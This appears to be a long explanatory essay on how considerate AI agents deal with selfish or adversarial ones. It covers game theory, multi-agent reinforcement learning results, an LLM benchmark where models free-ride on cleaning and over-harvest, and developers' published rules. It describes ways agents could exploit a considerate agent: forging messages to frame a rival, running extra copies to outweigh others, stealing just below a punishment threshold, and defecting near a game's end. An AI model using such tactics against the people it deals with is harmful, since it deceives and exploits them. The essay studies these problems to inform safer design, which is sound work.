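The philosopher David Gauthier offered a rule that does cover selfish agents. In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, he argued that it is rational to restrain oneself towards people who are disposed to do the same, and that nobody owes restraint to people who lack that disposition. He called people who have it constrained maximisers, and those who take every advantage straightforward maximisers. Others can partly see which kind a person is, so constrained maximisers benefit from cooperation that straightforward maximisers miss.

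The prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show how well they need to see. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability q. In all other cases both players defect and get 1. The average payoffs are then

constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

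straightforward: 1 + 4rq

In Gauthier's argument, restraint is advantageous if p/q is greater than 2 + (1 − r)/2r, where p is the probability of recognition, q is the probability of being fooled, and r is the constrained share of the population. When half the population is constrained, recognition has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as being fooled. When only a tenth is constrained, it has to be more than 6.5 times as likely. The argument therefore depends on how accurately people can judge one another, and it is weakest where exploiters are most common.

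Gauthier was explaining why self-interested people would accept moral limits. He acknowledged that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people with severe congenital disabilities, who may have nothing to offer in return. A considerate agent that followed his rule strictly would disregard many of those it was built to protect, such as the student with the allergy, who may never be able to do anything for the robot chef.

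Refusing to cooperate with an agent is also milder than ceasing to count its interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can defect against a defector and still regret the other's loss. An agent that gives the defector's interests zero weight would injure the defector to save itself a single step.

An agent that stops counting the interests of adversaries can do serious harm when it mistakes an innocent party for one. Suppose that one in 100 of the parties it meets is adversarial, and that its test for adversaries catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of innocent parties. Among 10,000 parties, it will flag 95 adversaries and 495 innocent ones, so about five in six of the parties whose interests it stops counting will have done nothing wrong. An attacker can make this worse by forging messages in a rival's name or provoking the rival into a hostile reply. Algorithms that withdraw concern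 after a defection have the same weakness if someone can fake the defection.

Lowering the coefficient, but not to zero, limits the damage. In the workshop example, the agent gives keys to both people as long as Victor's coefficient is above 0.2, because at 0.2 the value of sharing, 5 × 0.2 + 5, equals the 6 points that Dana gets from having the workshop to herself. A designer could let the agent stop believing Victor, stop doing him favours and reduce his coefficient to 0.3, and a false accusation still wouldn't lock him out. However, a real adversary would also keep some influence under this floor, which it could use by putting itself in harm's way.

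### The copying problem

Counting each AI agent as a separate party lets owners gain influence by running more agents. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only evening slot on a shared machine. The slot is worth 3 points to Ana and 5 to Ben, and each sends an AI agent to request it. A considerate agent gives every AI agent's interests a coefficient of 1 and awards the slot to the side with the higher total, so Ben gets it by 5 to 3. If Ana starts a second agent that makes the same request, her total rises to 6 and she gets the slot. Neither of her agents has exaggerated, but the considerate agent has counted her 3 points twice, and the real benefit has fallen from 5 to 3.

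If running each extra agent uses up half a point, Ana is still 2.5 points better off than if she had lost the slot. Ben can respond by running more agents himself. With five, his side totals 25, and Ana would need nine to beat it. Her eight extra agents would use up 4 points, more than the slot is worth to her. Ben keeps the slot, but he has used up 2 points on agents that only add to the count.

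Ben loses this contest if Ana has cheaper computing. At a tenth of a point each, she can afford up to 30 extra agents, which brings her total to 93. Ben would need 19 agents to stay ahead, and the 18 extra ones would cost him 9 points for a slot worth 5 to him. The considerate agent then favours whoever can run software most cheaply. Averaging instead of summing does not help, because it divides both totals by the same number of agents.

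On the stand-in view, a simple remedy is to give all of Ana's agents one shared coefficient. Alamdari and colleagues allow coefficients for groups and suggest that a vote within each group could determine what the group values. Ana's side would then count for 3 however many agents she ran. But the considerate agent has to know which agents are hers, so the remedy depends on identity checks, and Ana has a reason to run some of her agents under other names.

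If AI systems have welfare of their own, one coefficient per owner is no longer fair to them. But as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss in their 2021 paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a rule of one vote per mind could hand power to whoever makes the most copies, because software can be copied as fast as the hardware allows. They also discuss digital minds that would get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. Such minds could claim a large share of an impartial agent's help even if they were never copied.

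Baum sees injustice in both excluding and including AI systems. Excluding them just to avoid being outvoted would resemble apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority, but including them could give them control of the whole process. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum notes that people could change the values an AI system learns by changing who makes up society, for instance through fertility policy or genocide. Copying software would change society's makeup much faster.

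A partial solution is to separate what an AI agent wants for its owner from what it would gain itself. Suppose each AI agent would itself gain 0.1 points if its side got the evening slot. The considerate agent counts Ana's 3 points once and adds 0.1 for each of her agents, while Ben's side, with one agent, totals 5.1. Ana now needs 22 agents instead of two to get the slot, and she gains overall only if running each extra agent loses her less than about 0.14 points.

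She would still get the slot if copying took few resources. Once the agents existed, giving her the slot would even be right by the considerate agent's own standard, because their 2.2 points of welfare would be real. An agent could refuse to count copies made after the contest began, but it would then ignore real welfare because of when and why someone made those copies.

### What AI developers instruct

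Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that put principals first and protect others mainly through limits on harm and dishonesty. Anthropic defines Claude's principals as Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. Claude should give weight to its principals' instructions, but for others, such as third parties in a conversation, it should give weight only to their interests. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests, so it has a reason to bargain.

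Anthropic distinguishes between people and AI agents who are not Claude's principals. It wants Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of non-principal people in a conversation. It asks Claude to be courteous to non-principal AI agents if they maintain basic courtesy too, and Claude may treat an agent with suspicion once it becomes clear that the agent is adversarial or has ill intent. Withdrawing trust from an agent is much less drastic than no longer counting its interests, and does less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

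These rules also apply to copies of Claude. Another instance that negotiates for someone else is not a principal. If Claude directs other instances of itself, it should treat what they send back as information, not commands. Ten copies that repeat a demand therefore have no more authority over Claude than one. The rules do not settle how much weight the copies' interests should get, if they have any.

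Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, but makes an exception where the lack of firm commitments would create incentives for manipulation. Deciding who counts as an adversary looks like such a case, because a party can gain by hiding its own hostility or by making a rival look hostile. Yet Anthropic leaves that decision largely to Claude's judgement in context.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the rules around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent and also including harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, which gives outsiders' interests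 some weight. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

Some of the changes affect how far outsiders can rely on this protection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, but says Anthropic's Claude Opus thought it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI kept at the highest level a rule that models must treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if a task looks like a simulation or a test. It also added manipulation by third parties to its list of the main sources of risk, so the Spec now covers both outsiders a model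 might harm and outsiders who might misuse it.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Spec in which the model itself could become the exploiter. A user tells ChatGPT to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled. The airline's customer service says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, and must admit it failed and ask whether the user wants to pay. The airline is not a principal and its loss would be small, but it can keep making exceptions for the bereaved only if most people who ask for one are telling the truth.

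## What happens when considerate learners meet selfish ones

When an agent that counts everyone's interests meets one that counts only its own, how well the considerate agent does depends on how much it cares and on the game they are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, we can calculate the effect of caring exactly.

### How much concern it takes to cooperate

A player with caring coefficient w values each outcome at its own payoff plus w times the other player's. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the player cooperates if w is above 1/4. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the player cooperates only if w is above 2/3.

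A player with w = 1/2 therefore cooperates with a defector, getting 0 while the defector gets 5, but defects against a cooperator. It does this because helping a defector lowers its own payoff by less, and raises the other player's by more, than helping a cooperator does. Two players with w = 1/2 can't settle on mutual cooperation, because each prefers to defect if the other cooperates. In the only stable pairs of fixed choices, one player exploits the other, even though both care about each other's payoffs.

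Raising w above 2/3 solves this problem among considerate players but leaves them just as exposed to defectors. No value of w makes a player cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, because w would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/4.

Other games have different thresholds, but in each one w must exceed the player's loss from cooperating divided by the other player's gain. The table shows the thresholds for two more games, with payoffs from Leibo and colleagues. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In a stag hunt, two players can catch a stag only by working together, but each can defect by foraging safely alone.

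| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 3 each | 4 each |
| One defects: cooperator, defector | 0, 5 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both defect | 1 each | 0 each | 1 each |
| Cooperates with a defector if | w > 1/4 | always | w > 1/2 |
| Cooperates with a cooperator if | w > 2/3 | w > 1/2 | always |

In the stag hunt, a player with w below 1/2 matches its partner's choice to hunt or forage, which no player in the prisoner's dilemma does at any w. If w is higher and the player hunts alone, a selfish partner gains by joining the hunt, because it gets 4 for hunting and only 3 for foraging.

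The two thresholds are the same in some games, such as the Coin Game used in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020). An agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent with w above 1/2 leaves the other's coins alone whatever the other does. Selfish learners take every coin and average −0.5 each, while two agents that keep to their own colour average 0.5.

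### Stag hunts, where one considerate learner can be enough

Selfish learners often fail at stag hunts because they don't trust each other. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied a version where hunting together earns 2 each, foraging earns 1 whatever the other player does, and hunting alone earns a lower payoff that they varied. If hunting alone earns −2, a selfish player hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. A player that weighs its partner's payoff equally with its own needs only 37.5%, because it also counts the partner's gain from hunting together and the partner's loss if left to hunt alone. This player's threshold stays below 50% however low the payoff for hunting alone.

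Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that when either player cares more about the other's payoff, the pair ends up hunting from a wider range of starting beliefs. If one player is considerate enough, the pair should settle on hunting even when the other is selfish, because a partner that learns from experience sees the considerate player hunt more often and does better by joining in. In their simulations, pairs with one considerate learner did almost as well as pairs with two. A designer who cares only about one agent's score therefore has a reason to make that agent considerate.

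This worked less reliably in larger groups. With five players, one considerate agent could greatly improve the outcome if it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, where everyone else played only with it. If everyone played with everyone, one considerate agent had little influence. In a third game, each player chose an effort level from 0 to 5, and the lowest effort determined everyone's reward. Coordination stayed poor even when all five players were considerate.

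The effect of having one considerate agent also depended on the game. In one game, two agents on a small grid could collect plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. The stag chased whichever agent was closer, so that agent was likely to run into it alone while still exploring, and learned to avoid it. One considerate agent made little difference here. It helped more in a game where plants were worth more if both agents waited for them to ripen, because agents exploring at random often picked ripe plants.

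Selfish learners can also solve a stag hunt by giving each other gifts. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let agents give away part of their reward during training, which made hunting less risky for the recipient. The pairs learned to hunt together more often. In a game played once, the gifts disappeared by the end of training because giving never directly benefits the giver. Wang and colleagues object that building concern for others into agents requires someone with the power to force them to care. This objection is weaker against Peysakhovich and Lerer's result for pairs, which requires control over only one agent.

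Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a considerate agent in a social dilemma. They say that even in a stag hunt, the agent should play selfishly if its partner can't adapt enough to learn to hunt.

### What selfish learners learn in longer games

In games that last hundreds of steps, selfish agents must learn both whether to cooperate or defect and how to do it. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of selfish agents for 40 million steps in the apple-gathering game, where a player can remove its rival with a beam. Two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never got that time, so it did worse than either player in the aggressive pair.

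Giving the agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in this game and more cooperative in the wolf-hunting game. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being better able to learn the harder behaviour in each game. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. A more capable selfish partner may be better at exploiting or better at cooperating, depending on the task. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games.

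### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learners a dislike of unequal results. With N players, agent i learns from

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its own reward and the sums run over the other players j. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term is a penalty for having more, which they compare to guilt. Since players collect rewards at different times, each agent compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

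In theory, guilt protects a player better than a fixed weight on the other's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β to a guilt-prone player, so the player cooperates with a cooperator if β is above 0.4. Against a defector, the player can never be ahead, so guilt has no effect and the player defects.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five in two games that many later researchers adopted. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if someone leaves it to remove waste from the water supply, a job that earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points.

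When all five members felt guilt, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste in Cleanup, and the group earned much more than a selfish group. But guilt worked only if a large proportion of the group had it. The formula may explain why. A guilt-prone agent among four free-riders has no more than they do, so it feels no guilt and gains nothing by starting to clean. If one of the four does clean, the agent's guilt reflects only a quarter of the gap between them, because the formula averages over the other four members.

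Hughes and colleagues call their guilt-prone agents "quite exploitable", and Badjatiya and colleagues repeat the criticism. Their evidence is that agents cooperated only when the whole group was guilt-prone. This is good evidence that cooperation was fragile, but weaker evidence of exploitation, because the same result could occur if the guilt-prone agents stopped cleaning and nobody profited.

Envy had the opposite pattern. It didn't help in Cleanup, where fining someone doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined the others when they took too many. The group lost a great deal of reward to these fines. The envious agent also wasn't considerate in the usual sense, since it disliked others having more than it did and could reduce that dislike by making them poorer.

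### Who pays for a high group score

Concern for others can also take the form of a preferred division of rewards, which psychologists call social value orientation. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) represented the division as an angle whose tangent is the average reward of the others divided by the agent's own. A preferred angle of 0° means everything goes to the agent, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means everything goes to others. The agent learns from its own reward minus a penalty for the difference between the actual angle and the preferred one.

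McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. They drew five agents at random for each episode. They measured the group's total reward and how equally it was divided, where 1 means equal shares and 0 means that one agent gets everything.

| Preferred angle | Harvest reward | Harvest equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
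|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents that wanted equal shares earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Their penalty depends only on how the group divides its rewards, so it is the same whether everyone has one apple or a hundred. The all-altruist population had the highest total reward in Harvest, although a few agents received most of it. All the altruists wanted the others to have the apples, but someone had to eat them, and these few specialised in doing so.

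McKee and colleagues conclude that populations with varied preferences do better when equality is taken into account. Their comparison doesn't fully separate variety from the average level of concern, because they tested uniform populations at 0°, 45° and 90° but not at 75°, the average of some of their mixed populations. At 45°, where they tested both, the mixed population earned 6 in Cleanup and the uniform one earned 1. Even the most varied populations with an average of 75° had a standard deviation of about 11°, so fewer than one agent in 200 would prefer an angle below 45°. These results therefore didn't come from considerate agents holding out against selfish ones. Within one of these 75° populations, the more considerate agents, those with higher angles, did significantly more of the unrewarded cleaning.

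In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) recorded which agents cleaned in a two-player version of Cleanup, where attempts to clean failed half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it made at least 50 attempts in a 1,000-step episode. When both agents learned from the pair's average reward, all ten training runs ended with one cleaner and one free-rider. The cleaner earned about 5 of the pair's roughly 180 points per episode, or about 3%.

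Ten selfish pairs also ended up with one cleaner each. They earned only 120 points, but the cleaner got about 17%, or 20 points. Sharing rewards therefore raised the pair's total by half but reduced the cleaner's earnings, a loss that the totals alone would not show.

The free-rider in a reward-sharing pair wasn't exploiting the cleaner, because both agents had the same objective and the cleaner's included its partner's apples. But a considerate cleaner with a selfish partner could produce the same total. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to record each agent's contribution and objective.

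Wei and colleagues got a better result by combining concern for the other's reward with a preference for equal rewards. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, and the pair earned about 310 points, with the poorer agent getting nearly 40%. The sharing of work and rewards broke down again when an agent's own reward was given very little weight. Wei and colleagues note that the agents tended not to punish free-riders. They paired these agents only with others that had the same preferences, so they did not test how the agents would fare with a selfish partner.

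### Meeting strangers

An agent that has only trained with considerate partners may never have needed to defend itself. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios to test for this kind of problem. Researchers first train a population in a game, then place some of its members in the same game with agents they have never met. The trained agents already know the rules and the map, so a drop in performance should come from playing with unfamiliar agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept this approach, mixing familiar and unfamiliar partners.

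A single score can still hide which kinds of partner an agent copes with. *Beyond the high score* (2025) instead estimates separate abilities for each team of agents, such as forgiveness, reciprocity and following conventions. One team scored 0.77 for forgiveness but 0.45 for following conventions. Some estimates are very uncertain, including that team's score for an ability labelled "prosocial newcomers", which could lie between 0.31 and 0.86.

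The most recent test with unfamiliar partners, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), had language models play versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, such as which pair of tools removes which kind of waste. Five agents played five trials on the same map, keeping notes between trials. They couldn't communicate or see each other's scores. The researchers first tested teams whose agents all used the same model, then a mixed team of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and three open-source models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families.

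Even in the single-model teams, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." In the mixed team, DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning, and Claude's share of the work grew. Claude kept cleaning even though it noticed that another agent never did. Its return was far lower than in an all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Someone who chose models by their individual scores in this team would pass over Claude, even though it kept the river clean.

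In Harvest, a team of Claude agents kept the orchard alive much longer than other teams, though never for a full trial. In the mixed team, Claude gave up this restraint. It soon noted that "apples held back mostly go to others" and began eating them before they could regrow. The orchard then disappeared as quickly as it did with the less restrained models, and Claude's return fell to their level.

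The two games differ in what one agent can achieve alone. A single cooperator could keep the river clean, though this would leave it worse off, because a cleaned section stays clean for a while whether or not the others help. It could not save the orchard by holding back, because the next agent to pass can take any apple it leaves on a tree.

These results don't show that Claude cared about the other players. Guo and colleagues describe all the agents as pursuing only their own rewards, and a selfish agent may do best by cleaning alone if the alternative is no apples at all, as in the game of Chicken. Wei and colleagues' selfish pairs also ended up with one cleaner every time. Guo and colleagues tested only three maps and sets of hidden rules per game, and their free-riders were ordinary models that drifted into the role. Piche and colleagues' opponents are a harder test of whether a model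 can resist exploitation because they were trained purely for their own reward.

A considerate agent in a group also has trouble responding fairly once it notices a free-rider. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, it can answer defection with defection, which hurts only the player who defected first. If the main cleaner in a group of five stops working, the apples stop growing for everyone, including those who helped. A fine can target the free-rider alone, but the agent imposing it gives up some of its own reward, and in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest game the fines used up much of what the group had gained by preserving the apples.

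## Reciprocity: being considerate only to those who cooperate

No fixed caring coefficient makes a player cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, but a rule that responds to the partner's conduct can. The best-known such rule is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies its partner's previous move. Over ten rounds with a partner who always defects, this player earns 0 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 9, one point less than it would have earned by always defecting. With a partner who always cooperates, it earns 3 in every round, for a total of 30.

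### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the one with the highest average score won. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It also won the second, which had 63, although the new entrants knew the earlier result. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating promptly, forgiving, not trying to outscore its partner and being simple.

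Tit-for-tat never wins a match, because it never defects first and so can at best draw. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports 50,000 repetitions of a later tournament in which it won no matches. It does well overall because its partners do well with it. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that tit-for-tat is so predictable that the best reply is always to cooperate.

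Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. These programs suited tit-for-tat because they cooperated 75% of the time on average. When Knight and colleagues added 209 later strategies, none of Axelrod's entrants finished in the top 15. The new top strategies cooperated with each other but seemed to exploit weaker programs.

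### Judging a long course of action

Copying the partner's last move works when the only moves are "cooperate" and "defect". In the Coin Game, an agent loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. The partner's last move may have been "left", and whether that was cooperative depends on which coin lies to the left. Copying it could take the agent away from its own coin without affecting the partner.

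Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, replaced copying with a method they call approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Before meeting a partner, the agent practises against a copy of itself under two reward schemes. It learns a cooperative policy by maximising the sum of both players' rewards and a selfish policy by maximising only its own. It then plays one game with an unknown partner, starting with the cooperative policy, and does the following after each of the partner's moves:

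1. It compares the move with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen for the partner.
2. If they differ, it simulates how the game would continue after each of them, assuming that both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is an estimate of what the partner gained by deviating.
3. It adds this gain to a running debt.
4. If the debt exceeds a threshold T, the agent switches to the selfish policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times the debt, where α is greater than 1. Then it clears the debt and cooperates again.

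Suppose that T is 2, α is 1.5 and the partner gains 1 point from each coin it steals. The third theft brings the debt to 3, so the partner must lose more than 4.5 points during the punishment. If each player earns 0.1 points less per step when both are selfish than when both cooperate, the punishment has to last 46 steps. The partner gains 3 points from the thefts and loses 4.6 from the punishment, so it would have done better not to steal. The agent loses 6 points to the thefts and another 4.6 while punishing them.

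Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of agents in the Coin Game and then matched different strategies against each other. These are the average scores, with the agent's first and its partner's second:

| Agent's strategy | With a cooperative partner | With a selfish partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68, 68 | −56, 109 |
| Always selfish | 109, −56 | 2, 2 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 69, 65 | −14, 32 |

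A partner facing the conditional agent earns 65 by cooperating and 32 by being selfish, whereas with the unconditional cooperator it earns more by being selfish. But the conditional agent still scores −14 with a selfish partner, when it could have scored 2, because it offers to cooperate again after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that a partner could exploit these offers indefinitely in an endless game, and suggest raising α each time.

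They also tested a harsher agent that became permanently selfish the first time its partner made a move its own cooperative policy would not have chosen. Two of these agents earned only 2 points each, as if they had been selfish from the start. Separately trained cooperators take different routes to the same coins, and this agent treated every difference as a defection. The running debt avoids this problem because a harmless detour gains the partner nothing.

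In another test, a new selfish agent learned the game from scratch with a fixed partner. It learned to steal from a partner that always cooperated, but to cooperate with the conditional agent. Conditional cooperation can therefore also influence opponents that learn, at least in this game.

### When the agent cannot see its partner

To work out the debt, the agent must see what its partner does, know the partner's rewards and simulate the game. The agent in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses only its own past rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and plays selfishly while it is below.

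They tested this in a game called Fishery, where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on one side, swim across and mature on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so a cooperative agent lets the young fish go for its partner to catch once they mature. An agent with a greedy partner sees only that fewer mature fish arrive.

The threshold lies between what the agent would earn on average with a cooperative partner and what it would earn while cooperating with a selfish one. If these averages are 30 and 10 points per 100 steps, and the designer sets the slack to 0.25, the threshold is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25. An agent that averages 24 points fishes selfishly until its average recovers. A partner can restore cooperation sooner by letting extra fish through, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

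They proved two long-run guarantees for games where average rewards converge regardless of the starting position. If the partner always cooperates, both players eventually average as much as two cooperators would. If the partner's actions keep the agent's average reward below the threshold, the partner eventually averages no more than it would from mutual defection. In practice, the agent calculates its threshold from simulated games and allows for unlucky ones, so that it does not immediately mistake a run of poor catches for theft.

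Peysakhovich and Lerer showed the weakness of this method in a modified version of the video game Pong, where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2. The players get the best joint result by hitting the ball back and forth without scoring. In this version, the outcome-based agent did about as well as approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the loss to a one in ten chance of losing 20 points. The average loss was the same, but a victim could now go a long time without losing any points. Over 1,000 steps, a partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting against the outcome-based agent than by cooperating with it. Against approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which judges the expected effect of each move, the partner still earned 2.5 points more by cooperating.

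Judging by outcomes can also lead an agent to blame the wrong party. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person chooses which of two dice to throw to decide how to split money with another. One die usually gives an equal split and the other rarely does. An outcome-based agent would blame someone who chose the fair die and had bad luck. The human subjects also relied heavily on the result of the throw when deciding whom to punish.

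### Learning to match a partner's niceness

Both methods switch between full cooperation and selfishness. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), Eccles, Hughes and colleagues instead trained agents to match degrees of cooperation. Each agent, called an imitator, learns alongside a purely selfish agent called an innovator. The imitator estimates its expected future reward before and after each of the innovator's actions, and the difference is that action's "niceness". It keeps a running total of this niceness, in which older actions gradually count for less, and uses the same estimates to score its own conduct.

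The imitator then learns from its ordinary reward minus a penalty based on the squared difference between the two totals. If the innovator takes a coin that makes the imitator lose 2 points, the innovator's total falls to −2 while the imitator's stays at 0. The squared difference is 4, and the imitator can bring it back to 0 by taking one of the innovator's coins. The penalty also applies when the imitator is much less nice than a generous innovator.

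In the Coin Game, imitators made their selfish partners more cooperative, but did not achieve the near-perfect cooperation of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues think tit-for-tat did better because its sudden switch to selfishness gives a learning partner a clearer signal. Their imitation method worked better where cooperation was harder to define. In Cleanup, one selfish innovator learned to lead cleaning trips that four imitators then joined, and the group earned far more than five selfish agents.

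Reciprocity made cleaning profitable for the innovator but did not make it care about the other agents. It cleaned only because they would follow its example. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of the innovator together without imitators and let them continue learning, the cleaning soon declined.

### Mistakes and feuds

A single mistake can ruin cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. If one accidentally defects, the other retaliates in the next round while the first resumes cooperating, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A second mistake can leave both defecting every round, for 1 point each. If mistakes are independent and equally likely for both players, the pair spends a quarter of a very long game in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the mistakes are. Each player then averages 2.25 points per round,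 the same as if both chose at random. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) similarly finds that when players respond only to the other's last move, and always in the same way, any error rate above zero removes the advantage repetition gives cooperation.

Knight and colleagues repeated Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance of reversing each move. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost its lead. Borufsen's program, which can break a cycle of alternating defections, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

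The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. A player using generous tit-for-tat cooperates with a certain probability after their partner defects. With Axelrod's payoffs, that probability has to stay below one third, or the partner can gain by defecting occasionally. A partner who defects once gains 2 points immediately and then loses 3 if the player retaliates in the next round. If the player forgives half the time, the expected loss is 1.5 points, so the partner gains 0.5 points on average.

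Another rule, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 and changes one that earned 0 or 1. Two players using it recover from a mistake after one round of mutual defection. But against a constant defector, such a player alternates between cooperating and defecting. The defector earns 5 and 1 in turn, averaging 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) found that cooperation in simulated populations typically collapses after reciprocators gradually become too lenient. Strategies that remember two rounds can correct mistakes more reliably, and in large populations with frequent mutation they sustained almost full cooperation.

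Feuds can also arise without mistakes, because two cooperative agents may disagree about what cooperation requires. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) adapted the Coin Game so that the agents' combined reward is highest when they always collect certain coins together, but one of them benefits more. An agent that cares about equality may think it fair for the other to take an extra coin now and then, while an agent that maximises the total treats taking that coin as theft and retaliates.

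Stastny and colleagues reduced such conflicts by letting agents switch between several ideas of fairness. But flexible agents can be exploited in another way. In one of their simpler games, two players get nothing unless they agree on a split of either 4 and 1 or 2 and 2. If the player who would get 1 accepts either split, a partner who insists on maximising the total gets 4. If neither player will compromise, both get nothing.

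### Getting around the rule

The tolerance that protects honest partners from mistaken blame also lets dishonest partners take from the agent without being punished. Under approximate Markov tit-for-tat with a threshold of 2, a partner can safely steal two coins over the whole game, because the agent punishes only when the partner's debt exceeds 2. The outcome-based agent in the lake example instead tolerates a steady loss. A partner that keeps the agent's average at 26 points per 100 steps can take 4 points every 100 steps for as long as the game lasts.

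A partner can also wait to defect until there is too little time left for retaliation. In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting against tit-for-tat earns 5 instead of 3, and tit-for-tat cannot retaliate. If both players know which round is last and expect each other to defect in it, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod hid the length of the matches in his second tournament for this reason. In the worked coin example, stealing three coins becomes profitable when fewer than 30 steps remain, because the agent can then take back less than 3 points. Reputation among many agents could deter such a theft, but it does not protect the agent in a single game.

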